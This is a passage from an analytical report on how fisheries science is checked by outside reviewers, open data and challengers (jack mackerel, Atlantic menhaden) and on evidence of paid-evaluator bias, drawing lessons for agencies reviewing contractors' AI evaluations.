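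NMFS's catalogue entry *CIE Peer Reviews* states that NMFS has no role in selecting reviewers or approving the content of their reports. The CIE's own technical team reviews each report. The Office of Science and Technology then checks that the report answers every question in the contract, and NMFS publishes it.

The centre produced 528 reports from 1999 to 2011, or about 40 a year (Michaels and Shivlani, 2011, *Comparison of Scientific Review Processes Used in the Determination of Best Scientific Information Available*). That is a large number for a system of outside review, but each reviewer writes a separate report, so there were far fewer reviews than reports. Michaels worked for the fisheries service and Shivlani for the centre, so neither was a disinterested judge of how well the centre worked.

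Michaels and Shivlani recommend outside reviewers for new, influential or disputed science, but not for routine updates, because of the cost and delay. Reviewers with no ties are hard to find in such a specialised field, and the centre often has to pay for them to travel from abroad. The red snapper assessment was controversial, and the centre's reviewers took part in all three stages, from the data to the finished assessment. A reviewer who joins at the data stage can object to a bad catch series before the model depends on it, but is then less of an outsider at the final stage. The centre therefore rotates its experts so that nobody reviews the same work twice.

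### What the pollock reviewers were hired to do

The contract for the 2024 pollock review illustrates how much independence this system provides in practice. The service asked for three reviewers for up to ten days each. The contractor had to choose them and confirm their availability within two weeks of the award, and it sent their names to the service only after doing so. The reviewers would get the background documents at least two weeks before a three-day meeting in Seattle in May. Their draft reports were due two weeks after the meeting, and the final reports two weeks after that.

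The service had put the assessment's data, parameters and model on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so reviewers could rerun the model, change an assumption such as natural mortality, and see how the estimate changed. Anyone else who knew how to use the files could do the same. Under the contract, reviewers might have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which would allow the service to show them records that it can't publish. US law protects the confidentiality of individual catch reports, but lets the service publish totals that don't identify anyone's business.

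Most of the seven items in the terms of reference were technical, such as how much weight to give each survey, how to represent changes in the fishes' growth, and whether to let catchability vary with the timing of the survey. One much broader item asked the reviewers to evaluate the model's assumptions, its fit to the data and the main sources of uncertainty. That item would let a reviewer challenge natural mortality, which none of the seven mentions by name. The reviewers also had to say whether the assessment was the best scientific information available, and to criticise the service's review process.

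The service could not make payment depend on a favourable answer. It would accept any report that had the required format, addressed every item and arrived on time. The reviewers didn't have to agree, and the contract required them to give their own views, especially where these differed. Nobody could change the terms of reference once the review had begun, and any earlier change needed approval from both the service's representative and the contractor.

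The service kept some influence, however. It wrote the questions, assembled the reading list and paid for the work. It also specified that reviewers should have expertise in a particular kind of statistical model as implemented in Template Model Builder, the software to which it had converted the assessment the year before. This is sensible, because someone who doesn't know the software would spend most of the ten days learning it. But it also favours people who already think this kind of model is a good idea, and a sceptic might never be shortlisted. The contractor also depends on the service for the contract, although individual reviewers don't have to please the service to get paid.

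An AI agency could copy most of this with an ordinary purchase contract, without the new institutions that the proposals for independent verification organisations require. The broad item in the terms of reference would probably be the most important part to copy. If an agency asked reviewers only whether a contractor had calculated the margin of error correctly, they could truthfully answer yes without examining the faulty grader.

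### Files that anyone can download

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) is an intergovernmental body that advises European governments and others on fishing, covering more than 200 stocks a year. Its Transparent Assessment Framework is a website and a set of software tools for publishing the assessments behind that advice. Anyone can find an assessment there, download it and run it from any stage, according to ICES's *Transparent Assessment Framework*.

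ICES's *TAF* explains that the framework divides an analysis into four scripts, or short programs. The first prepares the data, the second runs the model, the third extracts the results, and the fourth makes the tables and figures for the report. Each script reads the files that the previous one wrote, so an outsider who suspects the model can start with the prepared data and change only the model. Outsiders who suspect a table can check it against the results without running the model. In the example above, an outsider could change *m* from 0% to 10% in the second script and see the limit double. Eisai had to go to court to get that kind of access to NICE's model.

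The tools also help the people who make the assessments. Scientists used to copy many numbers into their reports by hand, which ICES's *Scripted by TAF* (2021) described as prone to errors. A script can now do the copying. Pamela Woods, an Icelandic fisheries scientist, said that assessors often work alone and that passing on what they know takes a lot of effort. An agency that relies on one contractor for a complicated AI test could have the same problem if the contractor's main programmer left. The software is still in use and under development. Magnusson, Millar and Mosqueira released a new version in October 2026 (*Transparent Assessment Framework for Reproducible Research*, 2026).

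The framework limits outsiders in two important ways. The files become available only after ICES has released its advice, so the public can't use them to correct a mistake before governments receive the advice. And the open files contain aggregated data, according to ICES's launch report, *All systems go for new assessment framework*. They might give the total catch of three-year-old fish but not what each boat caught on each trip. Aggregating the data protects the fishers and still lets an outsider rerun the model, but an outsider who has only the total can't tell whether somebody left out a port's landings. The closest equivalent for an AI test would be to publish the number of correct answers in each subject without the individual grades.

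ICES's reviewers and advisers can also use the framework to rerun an assessment, and one of the scientists who tried it expected it to make audits easier. Anyone can rerun a model, but that doesn't mean anyone has. For an obscure deep-sea fish, there may be nobody outside the working group with both the skill and a reason to try.

### Data that scientists can borrow

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) works very differently because its scientists often need data from people they disagree with. Member governments, some for whaling and some against, nominate delegates to its Scientific Committee, which also includes invited experts and representatives of other international bodies. Much of the data belongs to national research institutes that spent years collecting it. The committee's Data Availability Agreement, adopted in 2003, is meant to give other scientists access while leaving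 the owners in control.

*Scientific Committee Handbook*, by Donovan and Hammond, describes the agreement's two procedures. Procedure A covers data for setting catch limits, and Procedure B covers data for other important advice, such as the status of a stock that nobody hunts. The committee's chair, vice-chair and head of science oversee both. Under Procedure A, scientists must submit papers that use the data by deadlines that depend on whether the method is new and whether the paper responds to someone else's analysis. This presumably gives the other side time to prepare an answer.

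Recipients must agree not to pass the data to anyone else or include raw data in their papers. They must offer the owner co-authorship, and the owner keeps the right to publish. After the meeting at which they present their paper, they must return the data and destroy any copies unless they get an extension. A scientist can therefore rerun an analysis or try a different one and report the results to the committee, but a reader of the resulting paper can't repeat the work. People have even disagreed about whether such papers may be cited. Wade, Baker and colleagues argued in *Citation of Scientific Committee Documents* that the agreement restricts publication of the data but not citation of the committee's papers.

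A draft protocol set conditions for access to data held by the Institute of Cetacean Research, which carried out Japan's research whaling. Under Procedure B, the institute promised to answer requests within two weeks and normally to approve any application that the whole committee had approved, but it kept the final decision. The investigators were supposed to include at least one of the institute's scientists, and the institute would consider how well the applicants cooperated with its staff. Working with the institute's scientists may help outsiders understand the data, but anyone who wants to show that the institute is wrong would have to do so with one of its scientists on the team.

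Opponents of lethal research also want to keep control of their data. The Southern Ocean Research Partnership's *Data availability protocol* allows the consortium, which studies whales without killing them, to refuse requests that overlap with its main projects or its students' work. The consortium normally expects to see a draft paper a month before anyone presents it. Scientists on both sides of the whaling dispute seem to fear that others will use their data before they do.

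The agreement works at least some of the time. When a workshop reviewed the results of Japan's Antarctic whaling programme from 1987/88 to 2004/05, participants had access to data from the programme under the agreement, as the IWC recorded in the workshop's report.

The catch records are less secret than the research data. According to the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the Commission publishes member countries' annual catches of large whales and supplies data to the public on request. A member of the public could check how many whales a country reported catching, but would find it much harder to check an estimate of how many were left.

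The committee has since introduced a check on those estimates that doesn't depend on a rival asking for the data. Under the IWC's *Scientific Committee Procedures for Submission, Review and Validation of Abundance Estimates* (2020), the committee can fully endorse an estimate for management advice only after its authors have submitted their data, code and input files to the Commission's Secretariat and someone has tested whether the results are reproducible. The files stay confidential. ICES lets anyone rerun an assessment but doesn't require it, whereas the IWC requires a rerun but lets few people see it. An AI agency with a held-out test could adopt the IWC's approach without publishing any of the questions.

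The committee can also order a specialist review, a code check or tests on simulated data, but final approval will then probably take more than a year. In the meantime, it can endorse the estimate provisionally and correct it later if necessary.

The committee also developed a way to set catch limits when scientists can't agree on the assumptions. According to the *Editorial* (2003) in the Commission's research journal, the method simulates many plausible versions of the stock, applies each candidate rule for setting catches to all of them, and rejects rules that perform badly in too many. It does not try to identify the "best" assessment. In the earlier example, if natural mortality could be between 0% and 10%, a limit of 40 tonnes would take between 10% and 20% of the stock, while a limit of 80 tonnes might take 40%. A cautious regulator would choose 40 tonnes without knowing the true mortality,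 and the fleet would miss out on 40 tonnes of catch if the higher mortality figure was right.

Scientists still disagree, because they have to decide which versions are plausible. In 2003 the committee compared six ways of managing minke whale catches in the western North Pacific under four theories about how many separate stocks lived there. Most members supported the option that did best across all four theories, but some preferred the one that did best under the theory they thought most likely. An outsider could follow that argument from a table of the theories and results, without seeing the confidential data.

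## What disputes over fish stock assessments revealed

Mathematically skilled outsiders have challenged official fish stock estimates in Australia and the United States. In 2012 an Australian mathematician claimed that nobody could reproduce an estimate of the jack mackerel stock. He was wrong, but the dispute exposed a more important weakness in the estimate. In the United States, scientists found an error in the natural mortality rate for Atlantic menhaden. The regulator corrected the error but rejected the rest of their case, and campaigners were still pursuing the dispute in November 2026.

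A university institute produced the Australian estimate with money from a charity, and a committee of state and federal scientists prepared the American assessment, so neither came from a contractor in the ordinary sense. The Australian regulator later paid the same institute to assess the same fishery, which is the closest parallel to an AI agency and its contractor.

### The jack mackerel estimate

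The Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA) sets catch limits for the Small Pelagic Fishery, where boats catch jack mackerel and other small schooling fish. For the 2012/13 season, it raised the limit for eastern jack mackerel from 5,000 to 10,100 tonnes, while the public was arguing about plans to bring in a "super trawler". The increase relied on an estimate by Francisco Neira of the Institute for Marine and Antarctic Studies (IMAS) at the University of Tasmania. AFMA had not ordered the study. According to *Application of daily egg production to estimate biomass of jack mackerel* (Neira, 2011), Neira sought outside funding and got it from a charitable trust.

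Neira used the daily egg production method. Scientists tow fine nets to count floating eggs, work out how many eggs the whole stock lays in a day, and divide by the number that each gram of adult fish lays:

$$B = \frac{P_0\,A\,W}{R\,F\,S}$$

Here *P*₀ is the number of eggs laid per square metre per day, *A* is the spawning area in square kilometres, and *W* is the average weight of a mature female in grams. *R* is the share of adults that are female, by weight, *F* is the number of eggs a female releases at a time, and *S* is the share of females that spawn on a given day. The stock *B* is in tonnes because the million square metres in a square kilometre cancel the million grams in a tonne.

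Neira put the jack mackerel stock at between about 115,000 and 169,000 tonnes, but warned that the figures were "largely imprecise". The eggs came from a 2002 survey that was designed for blue mackerel and took place outside jack mackerel's main spawning season. He had no Australian data on how often the females spawn, so he borrowed a value from related species. When he tried extreme values for the adult fish, the estimate ranged from 46,000 to 398,000 tonnes.

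The catch limit reflected little of this caution. The fishery's rules allowed a limit of up to 7.5% of the best available estimate. Advisers took that estimate to be 140,000 tonnes, so boats could take about 10,500 tonnes. The lowest figure in Neira's range would have allowed only 3,450 tonnes.

### Wadsley's challenge and the reply

Andrew Wadsley, a mathematician and risk auditor, had worked mostly in the petroleum and steel industries. Wadsley (2012), in *The Commonwealth Small Pelagic Fishery*, checked the statistics but not the biology. Neira had plotted the egg counts without listing the numbers, so Wadsley extracted them from the PDF. He also had to guess the method, because Neira referred readers to an earlier paper, which in turn cited two different procedures. Wadsley tried both and couldn't reproduce Neira's results with either.

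He concluded that Neira's calculation was wrong, that the stock was about 47,000 tonnes, and that the limit should be no more than 3,500. (His figure for egg production actually gives about 32,000 tonnes. He seems to have reached 47,000 by taking a third of 140,000.)

IMAS answered in a one-page statement, *Wadsley's claim that IMAS science is wrong* (2012). Wadsley had fitted his curve in Excel, which uses a different method from Neira's. IMAS scientists had repeated Neira's analysis and got the same results. The South Australian Research and Development Institute (SARDI) had also found the results repeatable and appropriate.

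The choice of method matters because eggs drift in patches, so a few counts are very large. Excel fits this kind of curve to the logarithms of the counts, which reduces the influence of those few. If three nets catch 1, 10 and 1,000 eggs, the ordinary average is 337, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 22.

IMAS then published a fuller check, *Re-analysis of mean daily egg production in jack mackerel* (Lyle, Hartmann and colleagues, 2012), which reproduced Neira's egg figures exactly from the original data, so Wadsley's main charge failed. But Lyle and colleagues also tried five other models from the scientific literature. Three gave results close to Neira's, and two gave values several times lower. One of those two was a log-linear model that SARDI scientists had recommended for sardine and that closely resembled Wadsley's curve.

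Lyle and colleagues gave these results only as eggs per day. In Neira's formula, the two low models imply a stock of roughly 17,000 to 29,000 tonnes, even smaller than Wadsley had claimed. An article in the Tasmanian Times (2012) did a similar conversion, argued that the limit should not exceed 1,500 tonnes, and asked why AFMA hadn't ordered such a simple re-analysis before setting it, which was a fair question. Lyle's team wanted the fishery's scientific advisers to choose a preferred method in advance, so that nobody could "cherry pick" an estimate afterwards.

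AFMA left most of the technical argument to IMAS. It later told a Senate inquiry that it based its limits on the best available science, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the Small Pelagic Fishery management framework*. A separate complaint concerned procedure, so even if it was correct, it could not establish how many fish there were. Andrew Wilkie, a member of parliament, had announced that the Commonwealth Ombudsman agreed AFMA had broken the law when it set the limit. Towers's *AFMA Chair Hits Out at Unlawful Quota Claims* reports a more combative reply from AFMA's chairman, Michael Egan, who said that the complaint concerned an "unintentional slip-up" by an advisory committee and that only AFMA's independent commission sets limits.

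The government's eventual response was mostly about the boats. In December 2014 it announced a permanent ban on fishing vessels longer than 130 metres, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Response to the Environment Tasmania campaign*. It also paid for new research on the fish.

### A new survey, and a survey that failed

In January 2014 two vessels surveyed the sea off eastern Australia for jack mackerel, one collecting eggs at 292 places while the other trawled for adults. Ward, Burnell and colleagues (2015), in *Summer spawning patterns and preliminary Daily Egg Production Method survey*, estimated the stock at 157,805 tonnes, with a 95% interval from about 60,000 to 359,000. They pointed out that this was close to Neira's estimate. The agreement looks less impressive when the two calculations are side by side:

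| | Neira, 2002 eggs | 2014 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs laid per square metre per day | 88 | 28.9 |
| Spawning area (km²) | 21,327 | 23,553 |
| Females spawning on a given day | 20% (borrowed) | 5.6% (measured) |
| Eggs per day from each gram of adult fish | 14.0 | 4.3 |
| Estimated stock (tonnes) | 134,000 | 158,000 |

The 2014 survey found a third as many eggs per square metre, but each gram of fish also laid about a third as many, so the two differences almost cancelled out. The fish could have been spawning less in January 2014 than in October 2002. Or Neira's borrowed value could have been much too high and his egg figure too high as well, with the two errors largely offsetting each other by chance. The new survey can't show which explanation is right, because nobody can go back and trawl for adults in 2002.

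Better data did largely settle the argument about models. With the sparse 2002 data, the choice of model had changed the answer about fivefold, but now it mattered much less. The log-linear model gave 17.9 eggs per square metre per day, and the other three averaged 28.9. Ward and colleagues rejected the lower figure because it was below the density of day-old eggs in their nets. Eggs die as they drift, so fish can't have laid fewer than were still alive a day later. Even with the rejected model, the stock would have been about 98,000 tonnes, twice Wadsley's figure.

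AFMA itself paid for a later assessment, *Fishery Assessment Report for the Small Pelagic Fishery* (Ward, Charitonidou and colleagues, 2025). The scientists worked at IMAS, and an AFMA officer approved their draft. The fishery's catch had grown from 20 tonnes in 2013–14 to 23,055 tonnes in 2023–24, which made a good estimate much more important. But the jack mackerel survey in January 2024 did not produce a reliable one, and the scientists reported that it had revealed serious gaps in knowledge of how the species reproduces.

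A contractor therefore told its client that an important measurement had not worked, and the client let it say so publicly. This is only mildly encouraging, because the scientists also recommended more research of the kind their institute does.

Two surveys of blue mackerel each put the stock at between 80,000 and 90,000 tonnes, partly because both used the same data on adult fish from South Australia. If those data were wrong, both estimates would be wrong in the same direction. Two AI evaluations could similarly agree because they used the same answer key.

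### The menhaden tags

Atlantic menhaden are small fish that factories turn into meal and oil. Striped bass and ospreys also eat them, so anglers and conservation groups want to leave more in the sea. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC) sets the catch limit.

From 2019 the commission's scientists took their natural mortality rate from a paper by Liljestrand, Wilberg and Schueller, who had analysed an experiment from the 1960s. Government researchers had put metal tags in more than a million menhaden, and magnets in the processing factories had picked out the tags from the caught fish. If nobody fishes, a natural mortality rate of *M* a year leaves a share of e^(−*M*) alive after a year. The paper's rate was 1.17, which means about 31% of the fish would survive. Older studies had put the rate at about 0.5, which means 61% would survive. As with the survey data in the earlier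 example, scientists who assume a higher natural mortality rate will estimate a larger stock from the same records.

Jerald Ault of the University of Miami wrote to the commission about the stock assessment in January 2020. In 2023 he submitted a re-analysis of the tagging data, later revised as *Understanding Atlantic Menhaden Population Demographics* (Ault, Luo and Porch 2025). The three put the rate at 0.56. Clarence Porch was not an outsider, since he heads the federal science centre that holds the fishery's records.

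The original researchers had given the challengers the model's code and input file. But the detailed records of fishing effort were confidential, so the challengers had to estimate how much fishing took place in each region. Fleming and Reed, two lawyers who supported the challengers, write in *Atlantic Menhaden Revised Natural Mortality Rate Estimate* (2025) that a fishing company, Ocean Harvesters, refused to let the government release the records, even though they were more than 55 years old.

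The commission's assessment committee set up a working group, which consulted both sides. In *Revised Estimates of Natural Mortality for Atlantic Menhaden*, Alhale, Brust and colleagues (2025) agreed that the original paper contained an error. Each factory used several magnets to recover tags. The original paper's record of recovered tags included only those from the first two magnets, but its calculation of how well the magnets worked was based on all of them.

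Suppose the first two magnets find 60% of tags and all the magnets together find 80%. If the record shows 60 tags from the first two magnets, boats caught 100 tagged fish. Dividing by 80% instead of 60% gives an estimate of 75, and the model will tend to count the missing 25 as natural deaths.

Correcting this lowered the rate to 0.92, or 40% survival. The working group also found that someone had supplied the 1970 landings instead of those for 1967, and that nobody could recreate the original fishing effort figures. Neither problem changed the result much.

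With the correction, the new assessment put the average weight of the stock since 1955 at 37% less than the previous one had, according to a commission statement quoted in an industry release in the Minster Community Post. The commission described this as a change in its understanding of the stock, not in the stock itself. In October 2025 it responded by cutting the 2026 limit by 20%, from 233,550 to 186,840 tonnes (SeafoodSource, *ASMFC approves 20 percent cuts to Atlantic menhaden quota for 2026*, 2025).

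### The part of the menhaden dispute that remains

Ault and Luo still thought 0.92 was far too high and recommended 0.52. They had let magnet efficiency vary from month to month until the model closely matched the number of tags found.

Alhale and colleagues objected that the tagging data can't be used to estimate both the mortality rate and the efficiency of the magnets. A tag can be missing because the fish died at sea or because the magnet missed it, so the model can fit the same data with higher mortality or with less efficient magnets. The 1960s researchers had measured the magnets' efficiency directly by adding almost 96,000 tagged fish to the factories' catches, and the challengers' values were generally lower than those tests showed. The challengers' model also placed the heaviest autumn fishing in the far north, when the fleet was actually off the Carolinas. These objections are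 strong, although Fleming and Reed replied that the working group had concentrated on a method the challengers used only as a diagnostic.

The challengers' best evidence came from formulas that predict natural mortality from a species' maximum age, which give about 0.54 for menhaden. But the 95% range for that prediction is 0.30 to 0.97, which includes both sides' figures. The working group's interval, 0.88 to 0.97, is probably too narrow because it doesn't account for uncertainty about which records to use. The group got a rate of 0.75 when it used a different, incomplete copy of the tagging data for the same years.

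The confidential records did not explain the disagreement. When the working group ran the challengers' method with the real fishing effort, the rate was 0.47, compared with 0.51 without it. But only people with access to the records could find that out, so the two sides argued for months about the refusal to share them.

The choice of referees was also awkward, because Amy Schueller, an author of the disputed paper, sat on the working group and co-wrote its report. In August 2025, Fleming and Reed asked the commission to exclude the paper's authors from the outside review. The challengers also caused a problem by delivering an updated manuscript, Ault and Luo (2025), *Investigation of Atlantic Menhaden Mortality Rates*, on 24 July. This was less than three weeks before the review meeting, and the assessment committee had no chance to examine it first. When ASMFC (2025) described the correction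 in its new assessment, it credited its own committee with identifying the error.

In November 2026 the commission cut the 2027 limit by 9%, although its own science indicated a 40% cut, according to *ASMFC Cuts 2027 Menhaden Quota Just 9%* (2026) in the anglers' magazine On The Water. The American Small Pelagics Network's *Forage Fish Campaign Demands Immediate Action on New Science* (2026) gave the industry's position and pointed out that the commission had examined the Miami research in 2024 and adopted a revised rate in 2025. That is accurate but leaves out that the commission had rejected the larger change. Each side argued for the number that suited it, yet the magnet error was real, and a reviewer who dismissed the challengers as interested parties would have missed it.

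### Which check answered which question

The table runs roughly from the shallowest check to the deepest.

| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did AFMA's advisory committee follow the law? | Ombudsman's inquiry into procedure | Reportedly not, but this said nothing about the stock |
| Did Neira's data produce his figures? | Rerunning the analysis | Yes, exactly |
| Did the menhaden paper treat the magnets correctly? | Rerunning it with the old factory records | No, and the rate fell from 1.17 to 0.92 |
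| Was 140,000 tonnes a reasonable estimate for jack mackerel? | Other models, then a new survey | Models disagreed about fivefold, and the survey supported a stock of about that size in 2014 |
| Is menhaden mortality 0.92 or 0.52? | Both sides' methods on the same data, and formulas based on maximum age | Unsettled |

Rerunning an analysis quickly settled disputes about what somebody had done with the data. It couldn't show which model was right, and Lyle's team would have found nothing wrong with Neira's estimate if they had stopped there. Reviewers should therefore be allowed to change the method as well as repeat it. A new tagging experiment could probably settle the menhaden question, but it would be slow and expensive.

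### Lessons for a review of AI evaluations

Wadsley spent much of his effort reconstructing numbers that Neira already had in a file. With the file and the code, he could have reproduced them within hours and moved on to the better question of why other models gave such different answers. The menhaden challengers had the code and found a specific mistake. Agencies should also make contractors keep their records in a usable form. The original digital records of the menhaden tags disappeared during a data transfer in the 1990s, and the working group had to ask a retired employee to help work out which magnets were which.

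The retired employee's help also shows why a review can't simply exclude everyone who took part in the original work. In both disputes, insiders checked the work of colleagues. Jeremy Lyle had co-written the earlier paper that Neira cited for his method. The insiders nevertheless reported findings that hurt their own side, but their critics had an easy reason to distrust their other findings. An AI agency could require the contractor to explain its work to the reviewer and leave the decision to someone with no stake in it.

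Time limits would also have helped. Under pressure from a national controversy, IMAS produced its re-analysis 15 days after Wadsley published his review, but the menhaden correction came more than five years after Ault's first letter. An agency could promise to answer any specific, documented criticism within a fixed period, such as 30 days. It could also set a closing date for new evidence before each review, which would apply to challengers as well.

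An answer should also deal with the decision at stake. IMAS's first statement defended Neira's arithmetic without mentioning that another standard method gave a much lower result. Its re-analysis disclosed this but left readers to convert eggs into tonnes. The menhaden working group did better by listing each point of disagreement, giving its decision and reasons, and rerunning the model with one change at a time to show how much each mattered. An AI contractor whose grader was challenged could do the same and report whether the corrected score is still above the agency's threshold.

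The Australian fishery sensibly lowers its catch limit when its survey evidence gets old. Boats may take up to 14% of the estimated jack mackerel stock for five seasons after a successful survey, but only 7% after that. This gives people who want to catch more fish a reason to support good surveys. An AI agency could impose stricter conditions on a model when the evidence about it is old or when a reviewer could not confirm that evidence.

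### Where AI evaluations differ

A correction to a fish stock estimate can be useful even years late, because the stock is still there. The menhaden dispute concerned an experiment from the 1960s, yet it changed the catch limit for 2026. AI developers replace their models within months, so a five-year dispute would be useful only for improving later tests. Deadlines therefore matter much more for AI evaluations than for fish stock assessments.

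Measurements are easier to repeat in AI than in fisheries, in principle. Nobody can survey the jack mackerel stock of 2002 again, but an evaluator can put the same questions to the same version of a model repeatedly, if the developer has kept that version and allows access to it. An agency could require the developer to keep a copy until the period for challenges has ended.

Disclosure creates more work in AI evaluation than in fisheries, because an agency that publishes its test questions has to replace them. But the menhaden dispute suggests that when data stay secret, people without access will go on suspecting that the data would prove them right.

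Ocean Harvesters could block access to old fishing records, but it couldn't stop scientists from tagging more menhaden, because nobody owns the wild fish. The developer of a closed AI model controls the model as well as many of the records, so a reviewer needs a right of access that also binds the developer. A contract between the agency and the contractor can't provide that right.

Fisheries regulators also get regular feedback. If they overestimate a stock for long enough, boats usually have to work harder to catch the same amount of fish, and the contractor for the Australian fishery checks for this every season. An AI agency that wrongly declares a model safe might get no warning until somebody uses the model to cause serious harm.

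## Whether dependence on a client changes an evaluator's findings

If contractors would report the same findings to any client, an agency can reasonably check their work itself. The case for outside reviewers or open data is much stronger if their findings tend to favor whoever pays them. The most useful experiments on this question involve pollution auditors and forensic psychologists rather than AI evaluators.

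A contractor that tests AI models for an agency can face three kinds of pressure, which need different remedies. It may want another contract from the agency, it may have ties to the developer whose model it tests, and politicians may pressure the agency itself.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must send the state regulator an audit every year. Under the system a court set up in 1996, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

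Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories. They picked 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one for two years. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
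- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

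Auditors under the old system often reported false readings. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' dust readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. One reason may be that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000.

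The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. By the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms were working under both systems. These firms reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the new system. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made almost all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

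Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

The researchers tested the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered, though it offers some hints. Under the new system, the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when pay for accuracy began. At plants under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if the colleges had recently rechecked their work, but a recent recheck made no such difference at plants under the new one. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have taken the money without reporting more accurately.

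They estimated the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, its benefits at $7,300. The regulator approved a similar system in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study.

### What changes when a government is the client

A developer that picks and pays its own evaluator is in much the same position as a Gujarat factory under the old system, so the experiment is good evidence for keeping developers out of the choice of evaluator. It supports the agency's case to that extent. When the Commission pays FAR.AI's consortium to test a model, the developer can't replace the consortium with a more lenient evaluator.

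The experiment provides less evidence about how dependence on the agency affects an evaluator's findings. The researchers raised the money for the central pool and wanted accurate readings, so no auditor in the new system was paid by someone who hoped for a particular result. A ministry trying to attract AI investors might hope for one.

Under the new system, the auditors still depended on a client. They presumably wanted to keep well-paid work, and the people running the programme could see who had been accurate. This dependence probably made the auditors more honest because the client measured accuracy and, in the second year, paid for it. An AI agency could get the same benefit by regrading a random 20% of a contractor's answers and considering the result when it awards the next contract. If the agency instead favours contractors whose reports it likes, their wish for more work will push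 them towards the answer it wants. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these an agency does unless it publishes how it scores its contractors.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

American courts often hear from psychologists and psychiatrists about how likely a sexual offender is to offend again. The prosecution hires some of these experts and the defence hires others. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether experts' scores depend on who hired them.

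The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes an experiment in which researchers offered 118 experienced experts a two-day workshop on risk assessment. In exchange, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of offenders. Weeks later, each expert met a real lawyer who pretended to represent one side, which the researchers had assigned at random. All the experts then scored the same four offenders. The researchers paid 108 experts, but Short (2024) gives the sample as 99 in a later summary, in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*.

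The experts used two instruments. The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits and leaves a good deal to the scorer's judgement, while the Static-99R is more standardised. On both, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. Short reports the sizes of the differences as *d*, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the chance that a random prosecution expert gives a higher score than a random defence expert is

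$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no bias, the chance would be 50%.

| Instrument | Size of the difference (*d*) | Chance that the prosecution expert scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R, statistically significant differences | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65% to 73% |
| Static-99R, not statistically significant | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54% to 62% |

These are large effects for one short meeting with a lawyer, especially since all the experts read the same files. Not every expert was biased, and those who were may not have noticed. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) reports that in follow-up surveys, experts knew such bias existed but often had a "blind spot" about their own. Murrie says in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun". A declaration of interests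 can't reveal a bias that the expert is unaware of.

Random assignment also rules out the possibility that lawyers had picked experts who already agreed with them, as they can in real cases. An earlier study of 23 Texas trials found a larger gap on the PCL-R (*d* = 1.03), and experts' own choices may contribute to such gaps. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. About 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. The 9% opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. An AI agency could similarly end up with contractors who share its views about AI risk, without asking anyone to change a result.

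The prosecution is part of the government, so this experiment is closer to an AI contractor's situation than the Gujarat experiment is. But it had no group working for a neutral client, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. The comparison also depends on whether the agency has taken a side, as a regulator does when it builds a case against a developer. An institute that runs routine tests on every new model may not resemble a prosecutor.

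The outside experts who read the Commission's file on a developer's behalf are in the same position as defence experts, so they are probably prone to the same bias.

Bias can affect results more when evaluators use judgement. In the earlier virology example, suppose 92 of the model's 200 answers are clearly right and 20 are borderline. A grader who accepts ten of the borderline answers gives the model 51%, while a grader who accepts six gives it 49%, which is below the agency's 50% threshold. Both graders could defend their grades. The agency can reduce this bias by not telling graders whose model they are grading or where the threshold is, though the people doing the elicitation will usually know which model they are using.

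### Later experiments on expert bias

Other researchers have had mixed results. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes a study in which McAuliff and Arter asked 100 specialists in witness suggestibility to review a police interview with an alleged child victim. Short reports that a much higher proportion of statements favoured the prosecution among specialists on its side than among those on the defence's side (*d* = 0.84). Short also found that 82 people who judged whether a police interrogation was coercive tended to favour their assigned side. In a second experiment with 38 people, information about an expert witness's duties did not reduce the bias, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest improvement.

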